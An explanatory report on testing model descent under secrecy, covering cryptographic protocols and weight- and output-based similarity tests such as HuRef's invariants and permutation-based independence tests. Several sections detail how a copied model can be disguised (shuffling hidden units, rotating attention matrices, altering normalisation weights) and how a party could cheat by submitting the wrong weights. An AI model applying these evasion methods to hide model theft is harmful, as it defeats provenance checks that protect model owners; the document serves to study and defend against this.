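# Testing whether one AI model descends from another while both models' weights stay secret

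## What does it mean to compare two models whose weights stay secret?

Companies A and B each sell access to a large language model but keep its weights on their own servers, so outsiders can only send in text and get text back. A suspects that B obtained a copy of A's model, through a theft, a leak or a broken licence, and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) instead of building its own. B denies this. Comparing the two models' weights would do much to settle the dispute. But A will not show its weights to a company it suspects of theft, and B will not show its weights to a competitor that may have invented the accusation to see them.

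Machine-learning researchers have ways to test whether one model descends from another, and cryptographers and chip makers have ways to compute on data while keeping it hidden. Testing descent under secrecy means combining the two, so that A, B and perhaps a court or a regulator have reason to believe the answer, while only the owner of each file can read it.

### What counts as descent

The files contain a language model's weights, the numbers it uses to turn input text into output text. The model's architecture is the fixed recipe of multiplications and additions that uses those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review written for governments, describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs, and calls a model "open-weight" when anyone can download them. A's and B's models are closed, meaning only each model's owner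 has its weights.

A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the model predicts its training text well. Fine-tuning skips most of that work by starting from weights that somebody has already trained and continuing on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Merging combines the weights of several trained models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. In distillation, the developer trains a model on another model's *outputs*, so the new model learns to imitate the old one's answers without copying its weights.

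B's model descends from A's if B obtained its weights by further training, merging or editing A's weights. Distillation does not count as descent here, though some definitions include it. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, treat two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even if both developers used the same data or one distilled the other's model. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, also separate ancestry of weights from similarity of behaviour. But the Model Provenance Constitution, a set of definitions published by the networking company Cisco, lists distillation as "indirect descent". If A's licence used Cisco's definition, B could breach it by distillation alone, which a test for copied weights is not designed to detect.

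Descent here means inheriting weights, because copying and distillation leave different traces. A developer who fine-tunes A starts from A's final weights, while one who distills A can train a model from fresh random weights to imitate A's answers. There is no particular reason to expect two long lists of random numbers to resemble each other.

Even a clear finding that the two sets of weights are related would not show that B copied A. One possible relation that Zhu and colleagues include is between two models that separate developers fine-tuned from a common ancestor. If A and B both began with the same open-weight model, their weights will resemble each other even though neither took anything from the other. A measure that treats the two models alike also gives the same number whether B copied A or A copied B. Somebody therefore has to check both models against the public ancestors they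 might share and establish which of the two existed first.

### The parts of a solution

A solution needs a similarity score, a way to compute it without disclosure, and a reason to believe the inputs.

The similarity score is a number computed from the two models that is high when one descends from the other and near zero when their developers trained them independently. A simple candidate is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute between A and B in terms of such a score. The owner of a parent model suspects another model, first compares the two models' answers, and requests the weights through legal channels once the suspicion is strong enough. A trusted authority then receives both models, computes a score *S*, and declares them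 to be of one family if *S* is at least a threshold *T*.

The dispute would go this way if an authority could see both models' weights. At the other extreme, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) examines what an owner can prove from queries or published text alone. The protocols described below replace the authority. They take in the weights in a protected form and output either the score or only whether it passed *T*.

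A protocol can compute the score of two files correctly and still give a worthless answer if B entered the weights of some other model. In this report, input binding means evidence that the weights entered are those of the model in dispute. Such evidence is harder to get than one might expect.

These parts can fail separately. Good cryptography can make the chance of a wrongly computed score negligible, but it doesn't reduce the chance that *T* is in the wrong place, which depends on how well the score separates related models from unrelated ones. Where to put *T* also depends on which mistake is worse. Cisco labels a doubtful pair as unrelated in its definitions, reasoning that a false finding of descent has immediate consequences, such as a licensing accusation, while other checks may still catch a case of descent that was missed. A company that fears theft might well prefer the opposite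 default.

### The tools

**Commitment.** A commitment lets a model's owner fix its weights without revealing them. The owner takes the weights *W* and a fresh random number *r*, computes a short value *C* = Com(*W*; *r*), and publishes *C*. The scheme has to be binding, so that the owner cannot later produce different weights that fit the same *C*, and hiding, so that nobody can work out anything about *W* from *C*. This requires trust in the mathematics and the software, but not in any person or company. However, a commitment does not prove that the owner committed to the right model. B could make a valid commitment to a model that it never sold to anyone.

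In a **zero-knowledge proof**, one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes the public "instance" from the secret "witness". In its example from encryption, the instance is a large number *N* and the witness is the pair of primes whose product is *N*. The prover shows that it knows these primes without revealing them. In a model comparison, the instance would contain the commitments, the score formula and the threshold, and the witness would be the weights.

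Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, define such a statement for permitted updates. The prover shows that it knows base weights *W*₀ and updated weights *W*₁ that match the published commitments *C*₀ and *C*₁, and that the difference *W*₁ − *W*₀ falls within an agreed class, for example that at most *k* of the weights changed. They require that an honest prover always succeeds (completeness), that a prover whose update breaks the rule has only a negligible chance of passing (soundness), and that the proof reveals nothing except that the update complies (zero-knowledge). The verifier therefore does not have to trust the prover. This is hard to apply to A and B because, in the ordinary form of these proofs, the prover must know the whole witness, which here includes both models' weights. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity* the party that did the fine-tuning has full access to the base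 model, but in the dispute between A and B nobody admits to having both files.

In **secure multiparty computation**, A and B each enter their weights, and their computers exchange messages from which neither side can reconstruct the other's input. At the end, each learns the score, or a less detailed answer they agreed on, without involving an outsider. Cryptographers call such a protocol secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that they couldn't also achieve against an imaginary trusted party who collects both inputs in private, does the calculation and returns only the result. This definition doesn't rule out false inputs or results that themselves reveal something about the weights, because the imaginary party would allow both.

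**Sealed hardware** is a processor with an isolated area, usually called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, requires that outsiders be unable to view the data in use or to alter the data or the program. It counts the machine's owner as an outsider. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor usually encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them.

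A and B would each inspect the comparison program, then send their weights in encrypted form. The hardware would return the score and an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program it is running. (RAND also uses "attestation" for assurances about a model's fairness or performance.) Both owners would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose keys back the signature, and trust that nobody with physical access is determined enough to break in. According to the Consortium, the technology generally does not aim to stop tampering during the chip's manufacture or sophisticated physical attacks, such as probing a chip with an electron microscope. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that the technology alone is not sufficient to secure an entire system.

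A human third party who simply receives both files remains an option too. The computing is then trivial and the trust is total.

### Curious parties and cheating parties

How much protection a joint computation needs depends on what the other side might do, and cryptographers distinguish two kinds of misbehaviour.

A curious (or "semi-honest") party follows the protocol correctly but keeps every message it receives and later studies them for anything they reveal. For example, a curious B runs the agreed software and reports the true result, then has an engineer try to recover some of A's weights from the logs. A protocol that is secure against curious parties guarantees that the engineer will learn nothing beyond what the result already implies.

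A cheating, or "malicious", party may send anything, whether or not the protocol allows it. B might alter an intermediate value so that the score falls below the threshold, or send malformed numbers chosen so that A's replies leak A's weights. A protocol that is safe against curious parties can fail completely against malicious ones, because its guarantee holds only if everyone follows the steps. Protecting against cheating generally takes more computation and communication. Parties who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it can compromise by using a protocol that catches each attempt with a known probability and relying on a penalty outside the protocol to deter cheating. That might suit two companies under a contract better than two that are already in court.

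B can also cheat by disconnecting if it sees the result first and dislikes it, so that A never receives a copy. With only two parties, there is no general way to prevent this, though a judge could still hold the disconnection against B.

What even the strongest of these protocols leaves open is the party that carries out every step faithfully on the wrong weights.

### Which tool fits which dispute

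If either A or B had released its weights, the other company would know both models and could act as the prover by itself. *HuRef* (2023), a method for fingerprinting language models, includes a scheme of this sort. The owner of a closed model computes its similarity to an open one and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone who has the open model can check. B could also act as the prover if outsiders had neither model but B had received A's weights under a licence. It could then prove things about both models to a regulator who sees neither. The parties need not be companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the same roles for a government that has to show its compliance to another government or to a third party.

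B's aim also matters. Sometimes B wants to prove descent, because a licence covers only models built on A's, or because a regulator approved one base model and a limited update to it. B can then point to a specific training history. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a model was produced from a public starting model by a declared training procedure, on a dataset the trainer had committed to. If B is instead accused of building on A's model, it has to prove independence, and it has no similarly short history to point to. It can show a score near zero, or try to prove its entire training run from a random start, which is a much larger statement to prove.

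How a dishonest B will cheat depends on what it wants to show. If it wants to show descent, it will submit something too close to A's model, such as a lightly altered copy, instead of the model it actually sells. Faking independence is very easy, because B can submit anything unrelated, even a file of random numbers if nobody checks that it works as a language model. When B wants to show independence, a low score is therefore weak evidence until something ties the submitted file to B's product. A high score is stronger evidence, since B has every reason to avoid one.

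| Situation | Who knows which weights | Tool that fits | The obvious way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model is public; B wants to prove descent | B knows both | Zero-knowledge proof by B | B commits to a near-copy of A's model, not to its own product |
| A's model is public; B stands accused and wants to prove independence | B knows both | Zero-knowledge proof by B | B commits to an unrelated model |
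| Both are secret, but B holds A's weights under a licence | B knows both; the verifier knows neither | Zero-knowledge proof by B about both commitments | B exceeds the permitted update and commits to a compliant model it does not sell |
| Both are secret; the owners cooperate | Each knows only its own | Joint computation secure against curious parties, sealed hardware, or a third party | Little reason to cheat, though either may study what it receives |
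| Both are secret; A accuses and B denies | Each knows only its own | Joint computation secure against cheats, or sealed hardware or a third party that both accept | B enters an unrelated model; A enters a common ancestor |

The bottom row is the dispute between A and B, and A's entry deserves as much suspicion as B's. Shang, Li and colleagues consider a claimant who wants credit for somebody else's model and presents a close relative of it, such as its grandparent, as their own. A could do this without seeing B's weights. If A guesses which open-weight model B started from, A can enter that model as its own, and an honest B will get a high score.

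## Which measurements of the weights show descent?

Whichever tool A and B choose, it needs a similarity score that B can't push down by altering a copied model.

### The angle between two lists of weights

Write all of a model's weights in a fixed order and they form one long vector. For two models with the same architecture and weight vectors *a* and *b*, the cosine of the angle between them is

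cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where |*a*| is the length of *a*. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Researchers often multiply it by 100.

*HuRef* compares LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, with ten models that other developers built from it. Some developers only fine-tuned it on instructions, while others trained it at length on Chinese text or extended it to images. All ten models scored between 99.5 and 99.9. Four independently trained models of the same size scored between 0.3 and 1.5.

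Fine-tuning barely changes the cosine because the total change to the weights is small compared with the weights. If it adds a change at right angles to *a* and a twentieth as long as *a*, the new cosine is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.9988. Independently trained models have a cosine near 0 because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

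This holds only once a model has done most of its training. *HuRef* gives the cosine between versions of a small model (350 million weights) saved 50,000 training steps apart. It was 56 between steps 10,000 and 60,000, and 94 between steps 310,000 and 360,000. So if B copied A's model early in training and did the rest of the training itself, the cosine could be far below 99 even though B's model descends from A's.

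B could also try to lower the cosine on purpose. The same researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with an extra penalty on its cosine with the original. When the cosine had fallen to 80, the model averaged 33% on eight standard benchmarks, roughly the level of guessing. Training is therefore a bad way to hide a copy, but B can hide one without training.

### Disguising a copy

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding, then passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

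The feed-forward part uses a matrix *W*₁ to compute several thousand intermediate numbers, called hidden units, and a matrix *W*₂ to combine them. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary. If B swaps units 5 and 9, by exchanging two columns of *W*₁ and the matching two rows of *W*₂, the model gives exactly the same answers. B can shuffle all the hidden units in every block this way. Most of these weights are then in different positions on B's list from their counterparts on A's, and the cosine between them drops sharply.

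B has even more ways to change the attention weights without changing the model's output. Attention uses four matrices: query (*Q*), key (*K*), value (*V*) and output (*O*). In the simplest form of attention, *Q* and *K* affect the result only through the product *QK*ᵀ, where ᵀ means exchanging rows and columns. B can pick any invertible matrix *C* and replace *Q* by *QC* and *K* by *K*(*C*⁻¹)ᵀ. The product stays the same, because *QC* · *C*⁻¹*K*ᵀ = *QK*ᵀ. A similar substitution works on *V* and *O*. B can also reorder the coordinates of the embeddings, as long as it makes the matching change to every matrix that uses them.

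B can apply all of these changes at once. They need no training data, and the model's answers stay the same.

### Products that cancel the disguise

The remedy in *HuRef* is to compare products of matrices in which these changes cancel. Let *X* be a table of embeddings with one row per token. For each block there are three invariants:

- *XQK*ᵀ*X*ᵀ, from the query and key matrices
- *XVOX*ᵀ, from the value and output matrices
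- *XW*₁*W*₂*X*ᵀ, from the feed-forward matrices

To see why the query-key product doesn't change, let *P* be the permutation matrix that reorders the embedding coordinates. After B's changes, *X* has become *XP*, *Q* has become *P*⁻¹*QC*, and *K* has become *P*⁻¹*K*(*C*⁻¹)ᵀ. The inverse of a permutation matrix is also its transpose, so the new product is

(*XP*)(*P*⁻¹*QC*)(*C*⁻¹*K*ᵀ*P*)(*P*⁻¹*X*ᵀ) = *XQK*ᵀ*X*ᵀ.

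Every *P* is next to a *P*⁻¹ and *C* is next to *C*⁻¹, so they all cancel. The same happens in the other two products.

This example has two tokens and two coordinates, and each cell lists the two rows of a matrix. B first uses a quarter turn as *C*, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and then also swaps the two embedding coordinates.

| | Original | After applying *C* | After also swapping coordinates |
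|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| *Q* | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (−2, 1), (−1, 0) | (−1, 0), (−2, 1) |
| *K* | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (−1, 1) | (−1, 1), (0, 1) |
| *QK*ᵀ | (1, 3), (0, 1) | (1, 3), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (3, 1) |
| *XQK*ᵀ*X*ᵀ | (1, 4), (1, 5) | (1, 4), (1, 5) | (1, 4), (1, 5) |

The dot product of the eight original numbers in *Q* and *K* with the eight that replace them in the middle column is 0, so the cosine of the weights is what one would expect from unrelated models. The bottom row, however, hasn't changed. The last column shows that the formula needs the embeddings because *QK*ᵀ alone changes when B reorders the coordinates.

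*X* contains only the 4,096 rarest vocabulary tokens that occur at least once in a large standard collection of text, because later training should disturb rare tokens least. The procedure computes the invariants for only the last two blocks. A model of any size yields six tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 100 million in all. The score is the cosine between two models' tables.

In results first published in 2023, the average score over all pairs among LLaMA-7B and 13 of its derivatives was 94.14 out of 100, compared with 0.38 among 28 independently trained models with between 774 million and 180 billion weights. The researchers also assigned each of 51 derivatives of 18 base models to the base with the highest score, and all 51 assignments were correct.

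These averages help little in setting the threshold *T*, which depends on the extremes. The lowest score between two relatives of LLaMA-7B was 75.6, for two models each made by training it further in a new language. The highest score between two supposedly unrelated models was 46.3, for OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, two sizes of one model family. GPT2-Large and Cerebras-GPT-1.3B, which come from different developers, scored 18.1. A threshold of 60 would have sorted all of these pairs correctly, while a threshold of 40 would have led to a false accusation for the OPT pair. The 51 correct assignments don't test a threshold, because the method only had to pick the closest of 18 candidates and the right one was always among them.

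### A disguise that the invariants miss

Zhu and colleagues showed that the list of rearrangements in *HuRef* misses some changes that preserve both the architecture and the outputs, although *HuRef* describes the list as complete.

The gap is in the normalisation step, which the original equations omit to reduce clutter. Before each attention or feed-forward part, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Let γ be the list of these weights and *D*(γ) the diagonal matrix with γ on its diagonal. B can rotate the whole embedding space with a rotation matrix *R*, replace γ by any non-zero numbers γ′, and compensate for both by replacing the next matrix, *Q*, with *D*(1/γ′)*R*ᵀ*D*(γ)*Q*. The model's outputs stay the same, but *XQ* becomes *XRD*(1/γ′)*R*ᵀ*D*(γ)*Q*, and *R* no longer cancels because *D*(1/γ′) is between it and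 *R*ᵀ.

Zhu and colleagues applied this disguise to Llama-2-7B and two of its fine-tunes, then compared all three with the original Llama-2-7B. The fine-tunes had scored between 99 and 100 on each invariant before the disguise. Afterwards, the three disguised models scored between 3 and 16, while three independent models scored between −1 and 13. The disguised models still scored a little higher on two of the three invariants, but such a small gap across six models is hardly enough to support an accusation.

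Algebraically, including the normalisation weights in the formula should fix this. In *XD*(γ)*QK*ᵀ*D*(γ)*X*ᵀ, the new γ′ cancels against 1/γ′, and then *R* cancels against *R*ᵀ. Anyone relying on this version would first have to measure how well it separates real models. It also closes only this gap, and Zhu and colleagues say they cannot list every change that leaves a deep model's outputs unchanged. They tried a different fix, searching for the rotation that best lines up one model with the other and undoing it. The search also found rotations that lined up independent models, so it was no use as evidence.

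### From a score to a probability

A judge must decide how surprising it is for two models to score 46. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the two models were independent. Their null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject, is that the models are independent. Separate random starts guarantee this independence.

In principle, A could estimate this probability by retraining its model many times from new random starts and counting how often the result resembles B's model as closely as the real one does. That would be far too expensive, but A can instead make copies of its model with the hidden units shuffled. The order of these units is arbitrary, which is also why B could shuffle them to disguise its model. The random starting weights are drawn the same way for every hidden unit, and the usual training algorithms update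 every unit by the same rule, so each shuffled copy was exactly as likely to come out of A's training as the real model. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.

The test makes, say, 99 copies of A's model with the units shuffled, and scores the original and each copy against B's model. If B's model is independent, the original's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes first with a probability of exactly 1 in 100. But if B fine-tuned A's model, unit 17 in one model still corresponds to unit 17 in the other. Each shuffle breaks that correspondence, so the original's score comes first.

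The guarantee requires A's training to treat its hidden units alike. A training method that set each unit's learning rate according to its position in the list would violate this requirement, but standard methods such as Adam meet it. The guarantee holds however B trained its model, so A doesn't have to trust B for the p-value to be valid. By symmetry, B could shuffle its own model instead and rely only on facts about its own training, which is useful when the two companies don't trust each other.

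With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. To get smaller values without making millions of copies, Zhu and colleagues take a feed-forward matrix with one row per hidden unit from each model. They compute the cosine between every row of A's matrix and every row of B's, and find the one-to-one pairing of rows with the best total similarity. For independent models this pairing is a random shuffle. For a model and its fine-tune, row 1 pairs with row 1, row 2 with row 2, and so on. If π(*i*) is the row of B's matrix that pairs with row *i* of A's, and *h* is the number of hidden units, Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing comes to this pattern:

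*r* = 1 − 6 Σ (π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)).

A standard formula turns *r* into a p-value for the block, and another combines the p-values of all the blocks into one.

The test set was 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, six of them trained from scratch and the rest derived from those six. They form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related and 141 independent. All 69 related pairs had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the software to represent. The p-values of the independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematical model whose developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training.

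The test also gave the same tiny p-value when it compared Llama 2 70B with Miqu, a model with 70 billion weights that leaked from the French company Mistral. It gave a p-value of 0.57 for Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture as Llama 2 70B but no shared ancestry with it.

An exact p-value also lets the parties limit the risk of one of the two possible errors, wrongly concluding that B's model descends from A's. If they agree to act only on p-values of 0.001 or less, an honest B with an independent model faces a one-in-a-thousand risk of this error. But a dishonest B can evade the test by shuffling the hidden units of a stolen copy before submitting it. When Zhu and colleagues compared their disguised copy of Llama-2-7B with the original, the p-value was 0.52.

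### Matching the hidden units

To detect disguised copies, Zhu and colleagues use a feature of Llama-style models that a disguise has to preserve. Each hidden unit *i* has two rows of weights, "gate" (*g*ᵢ) and "up" (*u*ᵢ). For an input *x*, the unit computes σ(*g*ᵢ · *x*) × (*u*ᵢ · *x*), where σ is a fixed function. Someone disguising B can move unit 17 to position 4,000, but they have to move both rows together to keep the model's output the same.

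This second, "robust" test runs the same texts through both models and records the results for every gate and up row. It pairs A's units with B's using the gate results, pairs them again using the up results, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Both pairings recover the same shuffle if B's model is a shuffled copy of A's, but there is no reason for them to agree if the models are independent.

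All 69 related pairs again scored below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, as did the disguised copies that had defeated the three invariants. Scores for the independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The score therefore behaves like a p-value, but nobody has proved that it is one, and the claim that B has to move both rows together is itself a conjecture. The 141 independent pairs also come from only six training runs from scratch, which can be combined in just 15 ways. That is enough to show that the test doesn't routinely flag independent models as related, but not that a score of one in a million would occur only once in a million independent pairs.

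Two models made by the same recipe are a harder test of false alarms. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same data, but with different random starting weights and data order. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the robust test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. They regard these values as broadly spread, and one value of 0.03 among four isn't very surprising. Still, the values fall at every step, and 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's training text, so a result from a full training run would be useful.

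To imitate a more determined thief, the researchers took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced the feed-forward part of each of its 32 blocks, one block at a time. Each replacement was twice as wide as the original part and was trained from random weights until it reproduced that part's outputs. The robust test still linked the replacement to Llama 2 every time, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶ in the weakest case and below 10⁻³⁰⁰ in 30 of the 32. The experiment did not simulate a thief who replaces all 32 parts at once, who would be a stronger opponent.

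This result also means that the robust test can respond to imitation as well as to copied weights. The replacement part started from new random weights, so its weights were not copied, but the test still linked it to the original. This probably matters little in a dispute, because B would need A's weights to see the outputs of a single block.

The test can also compare models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test matched each of the smaller model's 28 blocks to one of the larger model's 32. The larger model's blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 had no match, so these are presumably the ones Meta removed. For the smaller Llama 3.2-1B, the test matched 13 of 16 blocks. If a model has no gate and up rows, as in GPT-2, the tester first has to train a substitute feed-forward part that has them. After this step, GPT-2 and a fine-tune of it gave a p-value of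 about 10⁻⁶¹, while three independent pairs gave p-values between 0.36 and 0.77.

### Eigenvalues and activations

Some newer methods avoid pairing hidden units altogether. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, use the eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W* for each weight matrix *W*, which measure how strongly *W* stretches its inputs in different directions. They take the *k* largest eigenvalues, where *k* is half of the total, and summarise them in one number:

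α = 1 + *k* / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ₀).

The sum runs over those *k* eigenvalues λᵢ, and λ₀ is the next one down. Shuffling or rotating the rows or columns of *W* doesn't change the eigenvalues. Multiplying *W* by a constant multiplies them all by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio λᵢ/λ₀.

A model with 32 blocks and seven matrices per block gets a signature of 224 such numbers. To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues use Spearman's correlation again, this time to measure how closely α rises and falls in the same blocks in both models. They do this for each type of matrix and average the seven correlations. As defined, this requires both models to have the same number of blocks. They trace a model's origin by picking the base model with the most similar signature. They report that the signature supports such tracing in a collection of up to 499 models, and that further training changes it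 very little.

The protection is incomplete if B's developer is trying to hide descent. It covers shuffles, rotations and uniform scaling, but the developer can replace *Q* by *QC* for any invertible *C*, with a compensating change to *K*. If the developer multiplies one column of *Q* by ten and divides the matching column of *K* by ten, *QK*ᵀ stays the same while the eigenvalues of both matrices change. The developer could scramble the pattern across blocks by choosing a different *C* in each one. The trick with the normalisation weights similarly disrupts measurements of the gate and up matrices.

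The signature could also lead to false accusations of descent. Zhang and colleagues use it to predict benchmark scores, assuming that models with similar eigenvalue patterns have similar abilities. If that is right, two equally good models may resemble each other without being related.

Other methods compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a text. REEF, a method from 2024, runs 200 texts through both models and compares their activations with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is high when texts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. It doesn't depend on the order of the hidden units, and the two models can have different widths.

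In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested REEF on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, which give 7 related pairs and 84 unrelated ones. REEF treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated, but all 84 unrelated pairs scored above 0.5. Related pairs averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs 0.718, and the two ranges overlapped, so no threshold would fully separate them.

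Part of the cause is a statistical bias that appears when there are few texts and many dimensions. With 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, Tang and colleagues got a CKA of 0.976 between two tables of random numbers. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001. With the correction, unrelated pairs still averaged 0.646 on the REEF test, compared with 0.801 for related pairs. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored as more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

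The rest of the similarity seems to come mainly from training. In a separate comparison across all layers, the seven base models had an average corrected CKA of 0.69 with each other. Replacing their weights with random ones, while keeping the architectures, lowered the average to 0.46. Models trained on similar text apparently represent it in similar ways, whether or not they share an ancestor.

Tang and colleagues therefore propose TrFP, which measures how activations change from layer to layer. It records the size of each layer's update, how that update differs from the neighbouring layer's, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. They report that TrFP separates related from unrelated models and still works after fine-tuning, pruning, merging and shuffling. Given what they found about REEF, it would be wise to wait for other groups to test TrFP on models they choose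 themselves.

### Which measures suit a secret computation

Secrecy changes which measure is most practical. Protocols that compute on secret numbers are efficient for additions and multiplications in a fixed order. They are much less efficient for comparisons, and they can't skip a step depending on the data without revealing something about it. The three invariants need only a fixed series of multiplications and additions, plus a division and a square root at the end. Pairing hidden units takes far more computation. Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units per block, so comparing each of A's units with each of B's takes over 200 million cosines for a single block, before the search for the best pairing begins.

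Each owner can compute its own model's invariants, eigenvalues or activations in the ordinary way on its own machines, leaving only the final comparison to run on hidden numbers. For the spectral signature of a 32-block model, each side supplies only 224 numbers. This works only if each side trusts the other to calculate correctly. Otherwise the owner has to prove that it did so, or the protocol has to repeat the calculation on hidden weights, and then eigenvalues and passes through the whole model require much more computation.

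The table ranks the measures for a dispute without such trust, roughly from easiest to hardest to compute in secret. The last measure's result is also the hardest to manipulate.

| Measure | Work on each model | Work on both together | Models it can compare | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the weights | None | One sum of products over all weights | Same architecture | B shuffles the hidden units |
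| Three invariants | Matrix products in two blocks | One sum of products over 100 million numbers | Transformers of different sizes | B rotates the embeddings and changes the normalisation weights |
| Shuffle test on the distance between weights | 99 shuffles of one model | 100 distances over all weights | Same architecture | B shuffles the hidden units; no p-value below 0.01 |
| Spectral signature | Eigenvalues of every matrix | Rank correlation of 224 numbers for a 32-block model | Same number of blocks | B applies a different *C* in each block |
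| REEF | 200 texts through the model | Comparison of two 200-by-200 tables | Different architectures | All 84 unrelated pairs scored above its threshold |
| TrFP | Texts through the model | Comparison of two fingerprints under 0.3 MiB | Different widths | Needs testing by other groups |
| Exact test with paired rows | None | Search for the best pairing in every block | Same architecture | B shuffles the hidden units |
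| Robust test with gate and up rows | Texts through the model; a substitute part for some architectures | Two searches for the best pairing in every block | Different architectures | No exact guarantee |

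## Can the models' outputs settle the question without the weights?

Every measure described so far uses numbers from inside both models, so the owners need a way to hide them. A could avoid this by querying the model that B already sells access to and testing only its answers. Querying the product itself also makes it harder for B to submit the wrong model, though B could still recognise A's queries and have a different model answer them.

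### What comparisons of weights miss

The other reason to look at answers is distillation. If B bought a million answers from A's model and trained its own model on them, the hidden units in B's model have no counterparts in A's, and the independence tests on weights should give an unremarkable p-value. If A's licence forbids training on its outputs, A's accusation is true, but the tests would not support it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *The Shape of Ownership* that a distilled model may keep much of its source's behaviour even though its weights differ substantially.

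Counting how often two models agree on the same prompts is an unreliable test of descent, because models that learned from similar text give similar answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* shows this for a test by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), using two models from Pythia, an open-weight family by the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI trained the two separately, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Their similarity was 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between the first model and a real fine-tune of it. The test would have classified the independent pair as related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

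### Correlating B's probabilities with A's training order

The order of A's training data is much more distinctive than the answers A's model gives. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order is random, and B could not arrive at it by accident. A language model gives slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in its training than to texts from early on, because later training partly overwrites the effect of what came before. If B fine-tuned A's model, B's model should still give slightly higher probabilities to the texts A used late in training.

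The test has five steps:

1. A draws a random sample of *n* passages from its training data and notes the time *t*ᵢ at which its model trained on each passage *x*ᵢ.
2. A sends the passages to B's model and obtains the log-probability that the model gives each one, log *p*_B(*x*ᵢ).
3. A subtracts log *p*_R(*x*ᵢ), the log-probability under a reference model R that has no connection with A's training run. This removes much of the variation between predictable and unpredictable passages.
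4. A computes Spearman's rank correlation ρ between these differences and the times *t*ᵢ.
5. A converts ρ into a p-value through *t* = ρ√((*n* − 2)/(1 − ρ²)), which follows a standard distribution when the models are independent.

The p-value is exact for the same reason as in the shuffle test on hidden units. If B's model is independent of A's training run, every other order of A's texts was as likely as the real one. This holds even if B trained on the same texts, as long as B shuffled them itself.

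The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so A needs many passages. With ρ = 0.01, a sample of 10,000 passages gives *t* = 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is too weak to be useful. A million passages give *t* = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

The researchers tested 29 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and 12 derived from OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For 25 of the 29 Pythia derivatives, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less. The four exceptions were among the smallest models. Three of them had become much worse at predicting Pythia's training text, so in those cases a thief would have escaped detection but badly damaged the model. All 12 OLMo derivatives had p-values below 10⁻⁴, and nine were below 10⁻¹³. The six models that had trained on neither of the two Pythia orders all had p-values above 0.1.

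It is less clear how much text this took, because the paper's main text and appendix give different figures. The main text gives 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. The appendix gives 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia (6.4 million tokens) and 1 to 5 million passages for OLMo (64 million to 320 million tokens). The appendix's figures fit better with the researchers' estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 10⁻³. They estimate that such a test on GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, would cost $179 at May 2025 prices.

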